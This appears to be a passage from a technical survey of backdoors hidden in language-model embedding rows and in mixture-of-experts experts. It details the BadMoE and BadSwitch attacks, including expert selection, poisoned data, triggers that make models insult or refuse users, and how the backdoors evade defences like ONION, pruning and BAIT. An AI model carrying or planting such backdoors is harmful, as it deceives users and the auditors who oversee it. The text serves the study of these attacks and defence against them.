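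Comparing individual rows can reveal more, because an auditor can predict how an absent token's row should change. In a model with separate tables, the row should either match the original or have shrunk by the same factor as other absent tokens' rows. If its direction changed, the token occurred in the training data or someone edited the row. The size of the change helps distinguish these two cases. With Adam at a learning rate of 0.00002, one isolated occurrence moves each entry by roughly 0.0006, or 3% of a typical value of 0.02, whereas completely rewriting a row would usually change it far more. The comparison works best if the auditor can also count the tokens in the fine-tuning data.

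The original weights can also help with repair. *Fine-mixing* (2022) mixes a suspect model's weights with those of the clean pretrained model and then fine-tunes the result on a small clean dataset. For the embeddings, it uses word frequencies to find and remove rows that may contain a backdoor. *Diffusion Theory as a Scalpel* (2023) reports that fine-pruning, which doesn't use the original weights, defends language models poorly.

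Partly restoring a row may not be enough to remove a fingerprint. When Wang and colleagues mixed a marked Llama 2 with its unmarked chat version at a ratio of 7 to 3, UTF's fingerprint still worked every time, while FPEdit's success rate fell to 58%. A user could instead fully restore the original input row of every token absent from their data. If the model has separate input and output tables, this wouldn't affect its answers on that data unless it generated one of those tokens itself. It would remove a fingerprint like PlugAE's but not necessarily one like UTF's, which also changes the other weights. With tied embeddings, it would also change the output scores.

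GlitchPatch replaces glitch tokens with other spellings, which should also disable a backdoor stored in one of those tokens' rows, because the model would never read that row. This wouldn't help if the trigger were a token that the model handles normally.

### Why the under-training check misses altered rows

Without a trusted original, an auditor couldn't detect the 2021 attack on BERT by looking for rows of unusual length, because the altered row had exactly the same length as before. For each model, Yang, Wu and colleagues plotted their planted row and 1,000 others in two dimensions, and the planted row didn't stand out. This is only weak evidence that no outlier test would work, because reducing thousands of dimensions to two can hide a difference.

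*When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places* describes harmful tokens that enter a model when someone transfers vocabulary to it from another model. These tokens pass the standard under-training check.

The check identifies rows that training neglected, but a tampered row has been written to. If an attacker gives an unused token a working input row of ordinary length, the check may no longer flag that token. If the row stays short, the check may flag it, but only along with all the harmless unused tokens.

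In a model with separate input and output tables, an auditor could compare each token's two rows. If someone changed only the input row of an unused token, its output row would still resemble those of other unused tokens. This mismatch would justify investigation but wouldn't prove tampering, because start-of-text tokens show it in ordinary models too.

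## Backdoors in seldom-used experts: BadMoE

An expert in a mixture-of-experts model can also go unused on most inputs. It is much larger than an embedding row, and it processes whichever tokens a router sends to it rather than being tied to a single token. BadMoE (2025) hid backdoors in experts that the router seldom chose for a particular task. The attack worked, but the paper's own experiments suggest that its success hardly depended on the experts being seldom used.

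### How a layer chooses its experts

For each token, the router gives every expert a score. The layer runs only the $K$ experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs, weighted by those scores:

$$h(x) = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{top }K} \alpha_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

Here $x$ is the layer's input for the token, $E_i(x)$ the output of expert $i$, and $\alpha_i(x)$ its routing weight. Suppose a layer has eight experts and $K$ is 2. If experts 1 and 4 have the highest routing weights, 0.5 and 0.3, the layer computes $0.5E_1(x)+0.3E_4(x)$ and skips the other six. Some models also have shared experts, which process every token.

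A skipped expert gets no gradient from that token. He, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning*, write the average gradient for an expert's weights $\theta_i$ as

$$\nabla_{\theta_i} L = p_i \;\mathbb{E}\!\left[\alpha_i\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial h}\,\frac{\partial E_i}{\partial \theta_i}\;\Big|\;\text{expert } i \text{ chosen}\right]$$

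where $p_i$ is the share of tokens for which the router chooses the expert. Seldom-chosen experts therefore tend to fall further behind, and *Input Domain Aware MoE* (2025) warns that this imbalance can become irreversible.

Even so, an expert that processes a small share of the tokens can get a lot of training. In a trillion-token run, 1% is ten billion tokens.

### Load balancing

Developers counter the imbalance in two main ways. One is to add a penalty to the loss, which *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) gives for $n$ experts as

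$$L_{\text{aux}} = n\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i P_i$$

where $f_i$ is expert $i$'s share of all the router's choices and $P_i$ its average routing probability. With eight experts in perfect balance, every $f_i$ and $P_i$ is 1/8 and the penalty is 1. If the router sends everything to one expert with full confidence, the penalty is 8. A strong penalty can make the model worse at its main task. A weak one leaves some imbalance, because the router settles where the penalty and the ordinary loss cancel out.

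The other way is to add a bias to each expert's score. After each step, the training software raises the bias for experts that received too few tokens and lowers it for experts that received too many. *Rethinking MoE Load Balancing as Feedback Control* (Hou and Yurtsever, 2026) points out that these changes add up. If the software raises the bias by 0.001 per step and an idle expert's score is 0.05 too low, the router will choose that expert after about 50 steps.

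Both methods can keep nearly all experts in use. The four largest models in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) used a bias, and the number of experts with under 5% of an equal share fell to almost zero early in training and stayed there. *GatePro* (2025) reports that shallow layers typically had almost no unused experts within 4,000 steps, while deeper layers took longer.

However, token counts can overstate how much training an expert received. The bias affects which experts the router chooses but not their routing weights, which still come from the original scores. An expert chosen only because of the bias may therefore have a small weight and get a small gradient. In one test in *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance*, 26% of the experts chosen in the first mixture-of-experts layer were chosen only because of the bias with AdamW, and 53% with Muon.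 *Motif 3* (2026) describes monitoring a related failure during pretraining, in which an expert still receives tokens but contributes less and less to the output.

### How unevenly open models use their experts

An expert's usage score is the share of tokens for which the router chooses it:

$$r_i = \frac{\text{tokens for which the router chooses expert } i}{\text{all tokens}}$$

The scores in a layer add up to $K$, the number of experts chosen per token. With eight experts and two choices per token, an equal share is 2/8, or 0.25. If the router chooses an expert for 30 of 1,000 tokens, its score is 0.03, or 12% of an equal share. Hou and Yurtsever call experts below 25% of an equal share "under-trained", but they measure this over the last 2,000 training steps, so such an expert may have been chosen more often earlier, especially if the mix of training data changed.

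In *MoE-Sieve*, Manzoni (2026) measured expert use in three open models on ten datasets, including code, mathematics and Wikipedia text. The table gives averages over the datasets.

| Model | Shared experts | Routed experts per layer | Experts below half an equal share | Choices that went to the busiest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 0 | 64 | 28.5% | 53.0% |
| DeepSeek-MoE | 2 | 64 | 11.0% | 42.6% |
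| Qwen1.5-MoE | 4 | 60 | 5.2% | 37.4% |

Manzoni attributes the differences mainly to the shared experts, which take over general work that would otherwise fall unevenly on the routed ones.

Newer models differ just as much in how evenly they use their experts. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *DBES*, measured how far expert use departs from equality, with 0 for equal use. On medical questions, Qwen3-235B scored 0.99, GLM-4.6 0.47 and DeepSeek-R1 0.31. If the measure uses natural logarithms, a layer that spread its tokens equally over 37% of its experts and ignored the rest would also score 0.99. Nguyen, Pandit and colleagues (2026) report in *Least-Loaded Expert Parallelism* that one expert in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took up to 20% of a layer's load on mathematics problems, compared with about 3% under equal use. They consider mild imbalance a natural result of specialisation.

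The evidence on specialisation is mixed. Manzoni compared the busiest quarter of OLMoE's experts on different datasets. Two sets of programming tasks shared 83% of the experts that were in the busiest quarter for either set, but programming tasks and Wikipedia text shared only 13%. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, found an average overlap of about 87% between subjects such as law and physics, in OLMoE and two other models. But they normally recorded the routing only at the last token of multiple-choice questions, which often end the same way whatever the subject. This would make the overlap look larger.

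### The attack and its results

*BadMoE* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) applies the spare-capacity argument to whole experts. It assumes an attacker who downloads an open model, plants a backdoor and publishes the result as an improved version, with no control over the model after that.

For each task, BadMoE ran 200 clean examples through the model and ranked the experts in one layer by usage score. It normally altered two of the least-used experts, along with the model's attention modules, and left the router unchanged. One percent of the training examples contained the trigger.

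BadMoE tested Mixtral, OLMoE and DeepSeek-MoE on five tasks. In three tasks, the backdoor made the model misclassify the sentiment, topic or emotion of a text. In the other two, it made the model insult the user or refuse to answer. Average attack success was above 98% in 14 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset (sentiment had two datasets). The main exception was emotion in tweets, where it was 62% for Mixtral, 76% for OLMoE and 93% for DeepSeek-MoE.

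Without the trigger, classification accuracy was at most 0.7 percentage points below that of models fine-tuned only on clean data. DeepSeek-MoE produced the insult for only one of 2,464 ordinary inputs, and the other two models produced it for none.

### Why an altered expert needs routing weight

Wang and colleagues derived a limit on what an altered expert can do directly. Suppose the attacker changes the output of expert $i$ from $E_i(x)$ to $E_i(x)+\Delta_i(x)$. If the routing weights stay the same, the layer's output changes by

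$$\Delta h(x) = \sum_{i} \alpha_i(x)\,\Delta_i(x) \qquad\text{so}\qquad \lVert \Delta h(x)\rVert \le \Gamma\, m(x)$$

where the sum covers the altered experts that the router chose, $m(x)$ is their total routing weight, and $\Gamma$ is the largest change in any altered expert's output. If $\Gamma$ is 10 and the altered experts have a total weight of 0.02, the layer's output can change by at most 0.2. With a weight of 0.3, it can change by up to 3. If the router chooses none of them, the direct change is zero.

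The limit doesn't cover the altered attention modules, and later layers can amplify a small change. An attacker can also make up for a low routing weight by increasing $\Gamma$. When the trigger was present, one of DeepSeek-MoE's altered experts produced outputs about 15 times as large as on clean prompts. The routing probability of the altered pair, averaged over all tokens in the prompt, rose by only 0.4 percentage points.

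Wang and colleagues then tested whether the backdoor depended on these experts. Restoring the experts' original weights reduced attack success from at least 98% to 0 of 200 prompts in all three models, even with the altered attention modules in place. Restoring two other experts had no effect. But sending clean inputs to the altered experts never produced the insult, so an auditor can't expose this backdoor by forcing ordinary text through idle experts.

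### Little used on one task

The usage scores came from a single task, so they don't show that an expert was under-trained. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues deliberately altered two OLMoE experts that were little used on general instructions but very busy when the model summarised dialogues:

| Expert | Usage score on instructions (rank of 64) | Usage score on dialogues (rank of 64) |
|---|---|---|
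| 27 | 0.045 (55th) | 0.723 (1st) |
| 10 | 0.099 (35th) | 0.555 (2nd) |

An expert that processes 72% of the tokens in a dialogue, almost six times the average, has clearly learned something. The backdoor still worked on 499 of 500 triggered instructions, and the summaries were as good as a clean model's.

Mixtral used its two altered experts fairly often, even on the target task. On clean instructions, the backdoored model's router chose them for 20% and 22% of the tokens, not far below the average of 25%. OLMoE's altered pair was used much less, at 1.9% and 0.3% against an average of 12.5%.

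The attack also worked with busy experts. The table shows average attack success over three runs for different choices of experts.

| Experts altered | Mixtral, insults | OLMoE, insults | Mixtral, news topics | OLMoE, news topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least used | 97.8% | 99.5% | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| Medium use | 96.2% | 74.7% | 97.6% | 91.9% |
| Most used | 84.5% | 94.7% | 100.0% | 97.2% |
| Random | 80.8% | 95.3% | 97.7% | 98.4% |

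Attacks on the least-used experts succeeded most often in three of the four columns, but success didn't fall steadily as usage rose. Some results also varied by many points between runs. Altering little-used experts brought no visible benefit on clean inputs, where performance was about the same whichever experts the group altered. An attack that altered all of the layer's experts and used an ordinary fixed phrase as its trigger succeeded 98% of the time on Mixtral and 100% on OLMoE.

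### Seven general defences

Wang and colleagues tried seven defences designed for models without experts. These are the results for six of them against the insult backdoor in Mixtral, from a single run. Another language model rated the quality of clean answers from 1 to 10.

| Defence | What it does | Attack success | Quality of clean answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 100% | 5.89 |
| ONION | Deletes words that make the text less predictable | 96% | 5.08 |
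| Fine-tuning | Trains the model further on clean data | 98.5% | 5.96 |
| Pruning | Removes part of the network | 85.5% | 5.50 |
| Quantisation | Stores the weights less precisely | 99% | 5.90 |
| Decoding | Changes how the model picks its next token | 98% | 5.64 |
| CROW | Fine-tunes for more consistent internal states | 81.5% | 5.31 |

The seventh, BAIT, scans a model for planted outputs. It flagged none of the six backdoored models tested. Lowering its threshold wouldn't have helped with OLMoE, because the clean versions scored higher than the backdoored ones.

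Wang and colleagues suggest that pruning and fine-tuning fail because clean inputs seldom reach the altered experts. That explanation is weak for Mixtral, because its altered experts processed about a fifth of the clean tokens. The trigger's wording seems to matter more, at least for the ONION defense. ONION lowered attack success by 57 to 62 percentage points when the trigger was a fixed phrase, whether the attack had altered two experts or all of them. With BadMoE's triggers, the reduction was 1 to 3 points on Mixtral and 17 to 19 on OLMoE.

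### Removing or bypassing idle experts

Two further defences target little-used experts. One removes every expert whose usage score is below a cut-off. The other, rerouting, keeps all the experts but blocks the least-used ones in each layer (2 of 8 in Mixtral, 8 of 64 in OLMoE) and sends their tokens to other experts. ROUGE-1 measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary.

| Model | Defence | Attack success | Quality of clean answers | Dialogue summaries (ROUGE-1) | Product classification |
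|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | None | 100% | 5.89 | 38.2 | 74.8% |
| Mixtral | Removal | 0% | 3.27 | 29.8 | 46.3% |
| Mixtral | Rerouting | 18% | 5.30 | 36.0 | 56.3% |
| OLMoE | None | 100% | 5.43 | 31.6 | 52.0% |
| OLMoE | Removal | 0% | 2.93 | 5.9 | 24.0% |
| OLMoE | Rerouting | 0.5% | 4.47 | 22.1 | 47.0% |

Removing little-used experts stopped the backdoor but badly damaged performance on unrelated tasks. The usage cut-offs, 0.25 for Mixtral and 0.125 for OLMoE, equalled the average in each model, so the defence deleted every expert with below-average usage in every layer, probably around half of the total. The damage shows that these experts are necessary as a group, but not how much the two altered ones mattered. In a milder test, He and colleagues kept the busiest 75% of experts in gpt-oss and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, and performance still fell by more than 10%.

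Rerouting is less burdensome, but it works only if the altered experts rank at the very bottom by usage. The two OLMoE experts that were heavily used on dialogues ranked 55th and 35th on the attacked task. Blocking the eight least-used experts, ranked 57th to 64th, would have missed both.

### BadSwitch

BadSwitch, an attack from the same year, chooses experts by their sensitivity to the trigger. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Who Speaks for the Trigger?*, compared each expert's gradients on triggered and clean examples and selected the experts with the largest differences. Their score also includes the ratio of the two gradients, so an expert with very little gradient on clean data can rank high too, but only if it responds to the trigger.

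The choice of experts mattered more here. On film reviews, BadSwitch succeeded 90% of the time in Switch Transformer, an early mixture-of-experts model, compared with 53% and 42% when it used two randomly chosen groups of experts. Accuracy on reviews without the trigger was 87%, about the same as without an attack. Half of the training examples contained the trigger, a far larger share than in BadMoE.

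BadSwitch also restricts triggered inputs to the selected experts. An attacker who runs the service can do this, as in one of Zhao and colleagues' scenarios, but one who only publishes weights can't control the routing. When Wang and colleagues tested an adapted version with ordinary routing, its average success rate never exceeded 16%. An auditor should therefore check the software that runs a model as well as its weights, since the code could contain a rule that overrides the router.

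### What an audit of routing would need

As with neurons, an auditor measuring expert use needs varied text more than a lot of it. Manzoni found that a random 10% of a dataset usually identified nearly the same busiest experts as the full dataset, but that the busiest experts for code were mostly different from those for Wikipedia text.

The auditor also has to compare experts within each layer. Adding up use across layers hides much of the imbalance, because the expert in position 5, for example, may be used heavily in one layer and hardly at all in the next. In Manzoni's measurements, use varied four to five times as much within layers as in the totals across layers.

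Even a careful count of how often each expert is used may not reveal a backdoor. In Wang and colleagues' test, the altered experts' usage stayed below the median even when every input contained the trigger.

A trusted copy of the original model helps more. Wang and colleagues used one to compare a backdoored Mixtral with a version fine-tuned in the same way on clean data. Changes in routing hardly distinguished the two, as one might expect, since the attack doesn't modify the router. Changes in the size of the experts' outputs worked much better, flagging 55% of the test prompts as coming from a backdoored model, with 1% false alarms.

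Comparing each expert's weights with the original also identified both altered experts. But the changes were about as large as those from harmless fine-tuning, so their size didn't show which version had the backdoor. The choice of experts might help, because Manzoni's method for honest fine-tuning trains the experts used most on a task. A model in which only two little-used experts changed would therefore deserve a closer look, though an attacker could avoid this by altering heavily used experts instead.

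None of these comparisons shows whether an expert was under-trained. The audit of Laguna-XS.2, which found no dead neurons inside its experts, doesn't show this either, because it compared neurons only within each expert. To find out, the developer would have to record how many tokens each expert processed over the whole run, ideally weighting each token by its routing weight. For OLMoE, which has 16 layers of 64 experts, that would take 1,024 running totals.
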